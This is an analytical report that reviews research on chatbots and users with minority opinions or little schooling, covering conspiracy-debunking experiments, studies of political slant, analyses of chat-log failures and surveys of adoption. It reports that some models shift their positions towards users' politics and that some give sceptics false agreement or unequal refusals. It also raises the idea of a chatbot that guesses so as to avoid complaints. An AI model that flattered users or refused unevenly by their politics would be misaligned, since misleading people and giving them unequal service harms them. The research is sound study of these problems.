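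In an earlier study of firm believers, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against the theory for three rounds, using evidence that answered those reasons, or discussed something unrelated. The debunking chat lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated one in the first experiment and by 12.3 in the second. Follow-ups with participants from the first experiment after ten days and two months found that the effect had not shrunk. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, but even if they had all returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

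In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the debunking chat with GPT-5.2, and only 5.1% of participants dropped out before giving their final rating, compared with 2.4% in an unrelated chat and 0.8% among people who read a single debunking message. A dialogue that contradicts people may therefore drive some of them away, but the numbers are small (18 of 354 in the debunking chat), and dropout didn't differ significantly between conditions in a companion experiment with GPT-4. Participants were also being paid to finish, whereas someone using a chatbot at home can close the window at any time.

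The results on climate are weaker. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* reports that a tailored chat made people substantially less sure of their reservations about climate change or climate action, though the effect was smaller for Republicans. About 35% to 40% of the effect remained after a month. The ChatGPT experiments with climate sceptics were even less encouraging, so the engineer will probably keep most of his opinion whatever the chatbot tells him.

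A change of mind isn't a measure of good service either. None of these people had asked to have their minds changed, and some would resent a chatbot that tried. The experiments show only that many people who hold false beliefs can listen to an accurate answer, stay to the end and make some use of it. A developer whose chatbot infuriates such people therefore can't assume that accuracy is to blame.

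### Disagreement, disrespect, refusal and missing reasons

A low rating doesn't show which of several things a user disliked about an unwelcome answer. The chatbot may have disagreed with him. It may also have been disrespectful, for instance by mocking him or assuming bad motives. It may have refused to discuss the subject, or told him he was wrong without giving reasons. When the user is mistaken about a fact, an accurate answer has to disagree with him, but it doesn't have to do any of the other things. GPT-3 politely declined to discuss Black Lives Matter with one user because they disagreed. It gave no reasons for disagreeing, and accuracy didn't require it to take a side on that question.

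The audit can't separate these causes, but later experiments isolate one of them, the missing reasons. For the GPT-4 experiment in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues studied 1,290 believers in various conspiracy theories, changing one feature of the debunking chat at a time.

| Version of the chat | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking chat | 10.9 |
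| Model told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants warned that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chat presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. In that version, the model still told people their theory was false, but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. The experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about six points, so the other versions may not be exactly equal.

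In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested an answer with even less explanation. Some of their 1,224 participants had a debunking chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others read only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Compared with an unrelated chat, the debunking chat lowered belief by 13.1 points and the statement lowered it by about 4. About half of the debunking chat's effect remained a month later. Similarly, in the research on climate dialogues, a standard text on the scientific consensus did not make people less sure of their own reservations.

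Participants' comments afterwards fit these results. Those in *Just the Facts* who hadn't changed their minds complained that the model's answers lacked depth or evidence, and some thought it biased. Developers can act on the complaint about evidence without making the chatbot less accurate. The complaint about bias is harder to interpret, since people may call an answer biased simply because it contradicts their views.

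How much the model tried to build rapport was unrelated to how far people's belief fell, once the analysis accounted for the evidence it gave. But no version of the experiment made the model rude, so it didn't test the effect of contempt. Courtesy can also be part of decent service without changing anyone's mind. As *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out, an assistant can be supportive and still criticise.

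The version that only informed people is perhaps the most useful model for ordinary products, because it lowered belief about as much as the version that tried to persuade them. A chatbot could therefore answer the engineer's question with evidence about the sun and let him decide what to make of it.

### Someone who opposes a political movement

Opposition to Black Lives Matter may rest on false beliefs, but it isn't itself a false belief. A woman might oppose the movement because she thinks its protests made it harder to recruit police officers, and because she dislikes campaigns organised around race. A chatbot can check the claim about recruitment against evidence. Her dislike of such campaigns is a value judgment, so the accuracy argument doesn't apply to it.

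The satisfaction argument is stronger here than it was for the engineer. If a chatbot regularly displeases one side on questions with no correct answer, its developer can't explain this by pointing to the facts. The displeasure still doesn't prove unfairness, since she might be annoyed by any answer that mentions the other side. A better test is whether people who don't share her politics also notice a slant.

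Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran such a test in 2025. They had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 judgments in all. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

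Democrats perceived the slant too, so it is hard to dismiss as a complaint from the right. But a perceived slant doesn't prove bias, because an accurate answer can look partisan when the facts suit one party, as they do on the causes of climate change. That explanation is less convincing for this study because, as the abstract notes, its topics tended to involve trade-offs between values.

As a remedy, the researchers also prompted models to take a neutral stance. The answers expressed more ambivalence, and participants found them more neutral. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models, and the lab reports that satisfaction rose. A developer may therefore be able to improve satisfaction for the woman who opposes Black Lives Matter without making the chatbot say anything false. The same approach would be much riskier for the engineer, because an ambivalent answer about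 the sun would be misleading.

These results apply only loosely to people with minority opinions. Republicans are close to half of American voters, and chatbots could respond worse to an opinion that is rare in both parties, which a comparison of the parties wouldn't show. The models are also at least a year and a half old.

### Whether a user's stated politics change the answer

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether the same model treats people differently once it knows their politics, using 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most of them, the invented user gradually revealed an opinion over several messages, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for a clear reply. Two models scored, from 0 to 10, each position the system took. On climate change, 10 stood for the scientific consensus that warming is human-caused and serious.

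GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 averaged at least 9.8 with strong climate sceptics, almost the same as with people who firmly accepted the science. The engineer would get an equally accurate answer from any of these four, even if he disliked it. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing, but only 6.78 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it agreed outright that the warming was mostly natural. Gemma 4 was accurate when it took a position, but it took one in just over half of its answers to sceptics, compared with at least 96% of its answers to everyone else.

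Grok is the worst of the six chatbots for a sceptic by any standard that includes accuracy, though it may be the best if satisfaction alone is the measure. This is the clearest sign in the study of a service gap that harms an opinion minority, and the people it affects are unlikely to complain.

On abortion, the systems differed much more. GPT-5.5 nearly always gave an opinion, and on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, it averaged 8.40 with strong liberals and 4.82 with strong conservatives. It therefore gave liberals something close to their own view and conservatives a compromise. Claude gave an opinion in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Gemma never gave one. Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it endorses neither side, even if it describes both fully, so these refusals were often much more informative than GPT-3's.

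It isn't obvious which of these users got the worse service, since some people want a chatbot's opinion on abortion and others would find one presumptuous. The inequality is easier to object to than either policy, because neither developer tells users that their politics will affect whether they get an opinion. Timoneda observes that someone who gets no answer can't know that a different user got one. This is another weakness of satisfaction as a measure, because people can't be dissatisfied with unequal treatment they never see.

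Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found that models tend to shift their positions towards the user's. They tested ten models on contentious political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. When a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative, the difference in the model's position ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Even without a biography, swapping one side's vocabulary for the other's, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of cases for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

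Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also showed some sign of unequal refusal. It gave a usable answer to only 59% of the prompts that contained a biography, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. The prompts asked models to rate political statements, which people rarely request in real conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be quite different. Overall, current models seem more likely to lean towards people with strong political views than to refuse to answer them, so sycophancy is probably the greater danger for these users.

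### Several views, and the risk of false balance

Pluralists argue that a chatbot doesn't have to either side with the user or oppose them, as both arguments assume. On a question of value, it can set out several views with the best reasons for each. Both the woman who opposes Black Lives Matter and a supporter would read a fair statement of her position beside the case for the movement. Asking opponents whether they recognise their own reasons in such an answer is one way to check its quality. This would be more informative than measuring their satisfaction, since they can recognise their reasons and still dislike seeing other views presented beside them.

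Researchers can already make models give this kind of answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a model that agreed with users with one that stayed impartial and presented several perspectives. Two of its studies also included a model that challenged users. All the models had the same instructions on tone. If their tone differed, a low rating for the challenging model could be due to rudeness.

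The main objection is false balance. If a chatbot gives the solar and greenhouse explanations a paragraph each, readers may conclude that the evidence is evenly divided, even if every sentence is true. Gemma's replies to climate sceptics come close to this when they decline to take a position. They are also unfair, because people who accepted the science nearly always got a direct answer. A pluralist can reply that chatbots should state the evidence on questions of fact and present several views only on questions of value. Timoneda made this distinction by setting a neutral target for abortion and a fixed one for climate change.

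The difficulty is separating factual questions from questions of value. Whether to ban petrol cars depends on how much carbon the ban would save, which is a factual matter, and on how much freedom or money that saving is worth, which isn't. A chatbot can give the estimate and then describe several positions on the trade-off. But someone still has to decide which parts are factual, and people with minority opinions are often in the minority because they reject that decision. The engineer thinks the cause of warming is an open question. Under a pluralist rule, the chatbot would present his view of carbon taxes as one of several positions, but not his view of the sun's role in warming, and he may well leave as dissatisfied as before.

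Another form of pluralism relies on competition. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter by a co-author of the slant study, raises the possibility that different models could offer different, informed political views, so that no chatbot would have to please everyone. But people might choose the model that flatters them, which would make the market as a whole sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found little evidence that user choice or market forces push models toward sycophancy, though its authors caution that politics may be different.

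### Someone whose minority view later proves right

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium was often responsible. They were right, and shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. If a chatbot had existed in 1983 and told Marshall he was mistaken, it would have been wrong even though nearly every textbook supported its answer.

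The satisfaction argument leads to the right conclusion about Marshall, but only by luck. He would have been displeased and badly served, yet the argument would have led to the same conclusion if his theory had been nonsense. The first premise of the accuracy argument is ambiguous. If "accurate" means true, the chatbot failed him, but nobody could have known it at the time. If it means faithful to the best available evidence, the chatbot may have done its job, and the argument then discounts displeasure that was entirely justified.

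A better premise is that a chatbot should tell users what the evidence is and how strong it is. In 1983, that would have meant telling Marshall what most doctors believed, why they believed it, and that few had looked for bacteria because they assumed none could survive in stomach acid. He could have used that answer because it identifies the assumption he needed to test. A flat denial would have left that assumption out, and a refusal would have been even less useful.

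A chatbot gains little on common measures of accuracy by expressing uncertainty about an unorthodox claim and explaining what would settle it. Suppose people put 100 unorthodox claims of similar standing to a chatbot, and five later prove right. If it calls all 100 false, it scores 95%. If it calls each one "probably false" and explains what would settle the matter, it still scores 95% on a test that marks answers only as right or wrong. The difference between those answers could matter a great deal to the five people who were right.

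The persuasion experiments carry the same risk. The models argued against whatever theory the participant had named, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some conspiracies are real. In the experiments where models argued for or against conspiracy theories, an AI fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' claims as false and 2% as true. That 2% would be about 80 of the 3,996 participants, and a model assigned to argue against one of their claims would have been trying to talk someone out of a true belief. The fact-checker relied on what it could find online, so it would probably have rated Marshall's theory as false.

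Telling the model to be truthful helps somewhat. When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories it argued for by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the experiment without that instruction. Its arguments against theories remained about as effective as before. Most of the theories were false, so the instruction mostly favoured arguing against them. It should also make it harder for a model to argue people out of true theories, but the experiment included too few of those to test this.

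None of this means the engineer's theory about the sun deserves equal time. Few people had checked the assumption Marshall challenged, whereas researchers have measured the sun's output from space for more than four decades. A chatbot that explains how well people have tested each claim can treat the two men differently without knowing in advance who will turn out to be right.

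## What chat logs show about failure, frustration and giving up

Companies that run chatbots can't ask every user how a conversation went, but they can search the chat logs for users who complained or stopped replying. Both are imperfect signs of bad service, because many people say nothing after a bad answer, and everyone stops replying eventually, including those who got exactly what they wanted. So if people with little schooling or unpopular opinions did either more often than everyone else, that alone might not show that chatbots serve them worse.

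### How models sorted 100,000 conversations

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in return let researchers publish their anonymised conversations. Potts and Sudhof chose their sample at random after removing explicit and adversarial conversations and those in which ChatGPT refused immediately. Most of these refusals were probably responses to invalid input, but removing them means the study can't show whether ChatGPT refused some groups of users more often than others. Unequal refusals were a large part of the case against Claude 3 Opus in the MIT biography test.

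Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. In the first, three models tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error, a missed intention or a frustrated user. In the second, Claude Opus 4.6 read a short report of those tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether anything had gone wrong and whether the user had reacted. A failure was visible if the user reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot, expressing frustration or repeating the request. It was invisible if the user did not react, and mixed if the user reacted to some problems but missed others.

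| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| All failures | 62,557 | 100% |

A company that relied on complaints would find about one in eight failed conversations, or one in five if it also caught the mixed ones.

The 63% failure rate is high partly because the category is broad. It includes answers that were inadequate in ways the user never mentioned, and no user confirmed that any of these conversations had failed. The main evidence that the labels are reliable is a test on 10,000 conversations, in which a second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with Opus on 94% of the labelling decisions. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.62 when the two models worked from the conversations alone.

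The higher figure is less reassuring than it looks, because reading the same report made the two models more likely to agree even if the report was wrong. They agreed much less on the tags that went into the report, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.55 for missed intentions. The counts therefore show roughly how often conversations go wrong, but they are unreliable for judging any particular conversation.

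### Why so many failures are silent

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. Someone who never writes again can't correct the chatbot, so a failure in such a conversation is almost bound to be invisible. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, which is probably a better estimate of how often people let a failure pass when they are still there to object.

The invisible category also combines people who didn't notice a failure with people who noticed and said nothing. Two of the most common patterns mostly involve people who didn't notice. In what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. In the silent mismatch, it gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask. If Ray, the invented school-leaver, asks how to recover his withheld pay and gets a clear explanation of overtime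 rules, he may thank the chatbot and log off without learning how to get his money.

People can complain only about mistakes they recognise, and recognising a mistake often requires knowledge of the subject or a way to test the answer. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can see that something is wrong when a program doesn't run. Users who ask about tenancy law or medical advice have no such test. A group that asks mostly about subjects where it can't check the answers will complain less, even if it gets worse answers.

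### What a walkaway is

The most common pattern was the walkaway, in which a conversation ends without resolving the user's problem and without any complaint. Potts and Sudhof suggest that walkaways are common because the chatbot's failures often drive people to leave. That may be true of many walkaways, but chat logs don't show why someone stopped typing.

Someone who asks for ten boat names may dislike nine of them and leave happy with the tenth, but an annotator who thought the list was weak could still label the conversation a walkaway.

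The models had trouble with this label too. When they were given only the conversations, they agreed on whether there had been a walkaway just 49% of the time (kappa 0.16, the lowest of the seven specific patterns). With the shared report, kappa rose to 0.81. Both models were among the strongest of early 2026, so the conversations alone probably didn't contain enough information to tell whether the user had given up.

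This makes walkaway rates hard to compare between groups. Suppose graduates often leave after one reply because they can finish the work themselves, while people who left school at sixteen often leave because they can't follow the explanation. The two groups could have the same walkaway rate even though the chatbot helped one much more than the other. A walkaway also ends only one conversation, and the same person may open another an hour later.

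### The same messages put to newer models

WildChat's answers came from models that are now obsolete, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single messages from it and gave them to four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and the Sonnet and Opus versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The original answers had failed 41.7% of the time. The newer models failed less than 10% of the time, but the vast majority of their failures were still invisible.

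The design almost guarantees the second result. The people who wrote the messages never saw the new answers, so they couldn't complain about them. The re-run therefore provides little evidence about how often today's users don't complain about a failure.

The fall in failures is more informative, though it may be overstated. Potts and Sudhof argue that their annotator could detect failures in the old answers because it was far more capable than the models that wrote them. In the re-run, Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of models closer to its level, so it may have missed errors it would have made too.

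Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking for missing details in 21.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% for ChatGPT's original answers. That should help someone like Ray, whose first message leaves out most of the facts. But Sonnet 4.6 gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of cases, compared with 17.2% for ChatGPT, and a long answer is harder for a weak reader. Both differences are uncertain because the models agreed poorly on these two tags.

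### Skilled users complain far more often

In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the same two researchers compared conversations by the user's AI fluency. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations per month, from May 2023 to July 2025, from a larger release of WildChat. They excluded two unusual groups of conversations, one from users copying a viral image-generation prompt and the other apparently from an automated chat service for a video game. Some of the remaining 20,969 conversations were also in the earlier study.

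Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each conversation as high, moderate, low or minimal. It looked for 17 skilled behaviours, such as refining a request over several messages, and 7 unskilled ones, such as passively accepting what the chatbot wrote. The table compares conversations rated high with those rated minimal. Each of the last two rows is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures of that type.

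| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure, per 100 | 24 | 64 |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Visible failures per 100 conversations | 2.9 | 37.8 |
| Invisible failures per 100 conversations | 20.5 | 14.1 |

The most fluent users had about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations and the least fluent had about 3, a ratio of 13 to 1. Their total failures differed by less than 3 to 1. The gap in visible failures was larger because the most fluent users' failures were also about five times as likely to be visible.

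Suppose a company has equal numbers of conversations from the least and most fluent users and decides what to fix by counting visible failures. The least fluent users account for 27% of all failures but only 7% of the visible ones, so the company will give their problems about a quarter of the weight they deserve. It may even conclude that these users are its most satisfied. They had far fewer failures overall than the most fluent users, but more invisible failures per 100 conversations.

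The most fluent users failed more often because they attempted harder tasks, not because they were worse at using AI. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. They were also more likely to get a conversation partly back on track after something went wrong.

### Why fluency and failure are hard to separate

The fluency rating and the failure label both come from the same conversation, so they aren't independent. A user who writes "no, the second figure is wrong, try again" makes the failure visible and also shows fluency. If a user meets the same error and leaves, the failure is labelled invisible and the user is rated less fluent. Some of the gap between 12% and 59% therefore results from how fluency and visible failure are defined.

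The ratings also describe conversations, not people. A professor who asks for the capital of Mongolia and then leaves has shown no skilled behaviour, so the annotator may rate her as minimally fluent. She could be rated highly fluent if she spent the evening refining a grant proposal with the chatbot. Easy questions tend to get correct answers and need no follow-up, which may partly explain why the least fluent conversations failed so rarely.

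Potts and Sudhof tried to account for task difficulty with regressions that held constant task complexity, the number of messages, the number of skilled behaviours and the subject area. With these adjustments, greater fluency was associated with more success, and failures remained more visible when fluency was higher. But people write again when an answer is wrong, so the number of messages is partly a result of failure, and holding it constant can distort the comparison. The number of skilled behaviours is also so close to fluency that any association left after holding it constant is hard to interpret. The adjustments also don't remove the overlap between the fluency and failure labels.

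The logs don't record anyone's schooling, which is the larger problem for studying users with less formal education. If these users are also less fluent with AI, complaint counts will understate how often chatbots fail them. Lower fluency seems plausible on average, because graduates are more likely to use chatbots at work, though many individuals won't fit the pattern. The study is good evidence that complaint counts can mislead, but only indirect evidence about which groups they misrepresent.

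### Complaints from people who reject a correct answer

The logs don't record opinions either, and for users with minority opinions the error probably runs in the opposite direction, toward counting too many failures. A retired engineer who blames the sun for global warming may well reply to an accurate answer by saying the chatbot is wrong. A company that counts corrections and angry messages will count his reply as a failure. Potts and Sudhof's method partly guards against this because the report also includes a tag for factual errors, but the model that makes the final decision can't read the exchange to check who was right.

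If a chatbot gives in and agrees with a climate sceptic, the sceptic has no reason to complain. Complaint counts could therefore make a chatbot look worse when it gives sceptics accurate answers than when it tells them what they want to hear.

Complaint rates could overstate how badly a chatbot serves people with unpopular opinions and understate how badly it serves people with little schooling. An analyst who combined the two groups might find no gap, because these errors could cancel out.

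### What users report when someone asks them

Asking users can show whether they were satisfied even when they didn't say so in the chat. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) recruited 26 college students, who used ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and submitted conversations they thought worth reflecting on. The students rated their satisfaction with each conversation from 1 to 5 and could explain what they had wanted and how it had gone. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that it hadn't met their goal.

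The average rating across 194 conversations was 4.19, but 23.1% of the conversations failed. Even the failed ones averaged 3.02. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, while noting that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. This student had noticed the errors and worked around them, but nothing in the conversation marked it as a failure, and the log would look the same if the student had been fooled.

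The students chose which conversations to submit, so these figures aren't a general failure rate. They also leave out errors the students didn't notice, so the true number of factual errors may well be higher than the 7 counted among the 45 failures.

Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those without. Ojewale and colleagues therefore regard a long conversation as a sign of difficulty, whereas Potts and Sudhof treat repeated refinement as a sign of skill. Both can be right, because a user who rewrites a request four times may be skilled but is also doing what Shelby and colleagues call increased labour. One student abandoned a coding conversation because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". The researchers learned the reason from the student's note and couldn't have learned it from a log.

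Users who know they are dissatisfied often don't show it in their next message. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) then tested whether software could pick out the messages that followed those answers, using 824 messages from 107 English conversations. Of those messages, 17.8% came straight after an answer the user had disliked.

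Saito and colleagues scored each method by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a disliked answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random flagging would score 17.8%. The best methods scored about 33%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message, but about 20% when also given the answer the user was reacting to. In one case, it seems to have misclassified an ordinary change of subject as displeasure.

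Short messages were especially hard to classify. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, replied only "SHORTER". The unhappy messages that stood out however the researchers presented them averaged 27.6 words, while those that stood out more clearly when the software could compare them with the user's previous message averaged 10.4. These averages come from only 24 and 30 messages, but they suggest that logs could also undercount the frustration of people who find writing difficult, if those people keep their messages short.

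### Dissatisfaction depends on what users know

Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute some of users' difficulties with ChatGPT to a limited understanding of how large models work. That understanding is part of AI fluency, which is separate from knowledge of the subject under discussion. A user with little formal education may still know the subject well, as a mechanic who left school at sixteen knows more about gearboxes than most people with doctorates.

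*Speaking the Right Language* (2025) reports that users were less satisfied when the chatbot answered as though they knew less about the subject than they did, especially on complex tasks. They also tended to engage more when the answer was close to their own level. A language model estimated each user's expertise from the conversation. The results are correlational, and some users may have seemed expert because they were already arguing with a poor answer. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that everyone with little schooling wants simpler explanations, since a mechanic, for example, may already know a lot about gearboxes.

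In the experiments in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (answers the AI had made up) and least satisfied with refusals. A company trying to reduce complaints might therefore teach its chatbot to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Experts would catch some of the guesses, but people who know less about the subject would be more likely to believe them, so they would complain less even though the answers were worse.

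### Whether bad answers make people quit

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that students who got more faulty or inconsistent answers kept using ChatGPT for longer, with a hazard ratio of 0.01. The study used the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a public university in the north-eastern United States, a total of 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024.

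A hazard is the chance that someone who is still using the tool will stop in a given week. A hazard ratio is the factor by which that chance changes when some measure, such as the number of faulty answers, goes up by one step. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means that the chance halves. At 0.01, a one-step increase in faulty answers would cut a student's chance of stopping in a given week from 10% to about 0.1%, and it is very unlikely that faulty answers make students so much less likely to stop.

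The estimate is so extreme partly because the analysis used 23 measures of behaviour to explain the histories of 36 students. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten people who quit for every measure, which would mean 230 here. With fewer than two students per measure, a model can fit chance patterns in the sample almost perfectly.

The study also didn't observe anyone quitting ChatGPT. Ammari and colleagues treated a student's last donated message as the point of disengagement, but the records ended when the students donated them, in or after October 2023 or January 2024. A student who kept using ChatGPT after that still counted as having stopped. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis describes how long the donated records lasted, not when students stopped using ChatGPT.

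Longer use also gives people more chances to encounter errors. If ChatGPT gave every student one faulty answer a month, and these answers had no effect on anyone's behaviour, a student with a ten-month history would have seen ten and a student with a two-month history would have seen two. Comparing these totals without allowing for time would make faulty answers seem to prolong use. Persisting within a single conversation also gives people more chances to encounter errors. In one session of 141 turns, a student kept submitting flawed commands in the programming language R to see whether ChatGPT would catch the mistakes, and encountered many errors.

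The study's other analysis suggests the opposite. Ammari and colleagues predicted how much each student would use ChatGPT from their activity the week before. When faulty answers were one standard deviation more common, students had about 9 fewer interactions the following week. Expressions of frustration preceded a drop of about 12 interactions, and statements by ChatGPT that it couldn't do something preceded a similar drop.

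These results fit the idea that bad experiences put people off, at least briefly. The researchers note that a heavy assignment period could also produce such a pattern. A student might struggle with a programming assignment for a week, hand it in, and have nothing to ask about the next week.

Apologies from ChatGPT had the strongest association with greater use, at about 31 more interactions the following week. Ammari and colleagues argue that students value having a mistake acknowledged and repaired. But the count includes apologies that repaired nothing. In one 91-turn debugging conversation, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns without producing a working fix, and the student never came back to the problem. Apologies are also most common in long, busy conversations, so they may partly show that a student was already using ChatGPT heavily.

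Everyone in the sample was a university student, and the researchers collected no demographic information. The findings therefore can't show whether people with less education are more easily discouraged.

### Engineers who carry on regardless

Software engineers also seem to tolerate failure well. In *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering*, Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025) surveyed 62 engineers, 35 in industry and 27 in universities. When a model failed to help, 48 said their motivation was unaffected, 13 said it fell and one said it rose. Even so, just over half of the emotions they described were frustration or related feelings, such as annoyance and anger.

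The survey question was about their motivation to finish the task, not their willingness to keep using the model. An engineer who gives up on the chatbot and writes the code by hand is still motivated to finish. Some respondents did abandon the model and turned to a search engine or their own experience. The survey therefore doesn't show that 48 of the 62 would stay with a tool that kept failing them.

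When the engineers got an unexpected answer, 41 of the 62 usually changed the prompt and tried again, 12 gave the model feedback and 2 did nothing. Most of their failures would therefore be fairly easy to find in a log. This is consistent with the fluency study, since 58 of the engineers described themselves as familiar or very familiar with language models.

The engineers who felt disappointed, sad or guilty often blamed themselves for writing a poor prompt. People who think a bad answer is their own fault have little reason to complain about it. If self-blame is more common among people who lack confidence in their writing or their knowledge of computers, their frustration may be especially hard to detect. The survey can't test this, because its respondents were professionals who work with software.

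The engineers also had other tools they could use, which Martinez Montes and Khojah think kept them motivated. Ray has no colleague who knows employment law, and he can't afford the lawyer the chatbot recommended. If his conversation fails, he may give up on the money as well, and the log will contain one question and no complaint.

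## Who stops using chatbots, who never starts, and the reasons they give

Chat logs don't show why someone stops using chatbots. If a chatbot fails to help a worker recover his pay and he never uses one again, researchers have to ask him why. A useful survey would cover whether people have ever used a chatbot, when they stopped and what put them off. The large national surveys mostly cover only current use.

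### Half of American adults use a chatbot

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 49% use chatbots and 51% don't.

| Group | Share who use chatbots |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
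| Upper income | 66% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 49% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 50% |

The one-point difference between the parties is smaller than the survey's margin of error. But we can't learn much from this about people with minority opinions, because each party's average combines people whose views are rare within the party with everyone else in it.

Pew's published breakdown leaves out education, although Pew has the data and uses it to weight the sample. In Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), 53% of Americans with a high school education or less had asked a chatbot a question, compared with 55% of those with some college or a two-year degree and 67% of those with at least a four-year degree. The 14-point gap between the least and most educated groups is the same as for search engine use (79% against 93%), so some of the difference may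 come from how much people do online in general rather than from anything specific to chatbots.

The gap is wider in Europe. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 49% of highly educated people in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 26% of those with a medium level of education and 22% of those with little or no formal education. Age probably explains part of this gap, because older Europeans tend to have had less schooling and use generative AI less: 7% of people aged 65 to 74 had used it, compared with 64% of those aged 16 to 24. Euronews (2026) reported that highly educated people used AI tools the most in every EU country analysed except Ireland, where people with a low level of education used them the most.

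### Former users and people who never began

Pew changed its question between its last two surveys on chatbot use, from "Have you ever used" a chatbot in 2024 to "Do you ever use" one in 2026 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Someone who tried ChatGPT for a month and gave up should answer yes to the first and no to the second. Pew didn't ask the 2,502 non-users in the 2026 survey whether they had ever used a chatbot, so the 51% includes both people who quit and people who never started. Eurostat's question about the previous three months has the same problem.

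Without that distinction, these surveys can't show how many people quit or whether one group quits more than another. Two groups with the same level of use could have very different quit rates.

| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have tried a chatbot | 55 | 75 |
| Tried one and stopped | 6 | 26 |
| Use one now | 49 | 49 |
| Share of those who tried it who stopped | 11% | 35% |

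So one party could be quitting chatbots three times as often as the other, even though Pew's figures for Republicans and Democrats are nearly identical. Similarly, the education gap could exist because people with less schooling are less likely to try a chatbot, even if those who do are just as likely as anyone else to keep using it.

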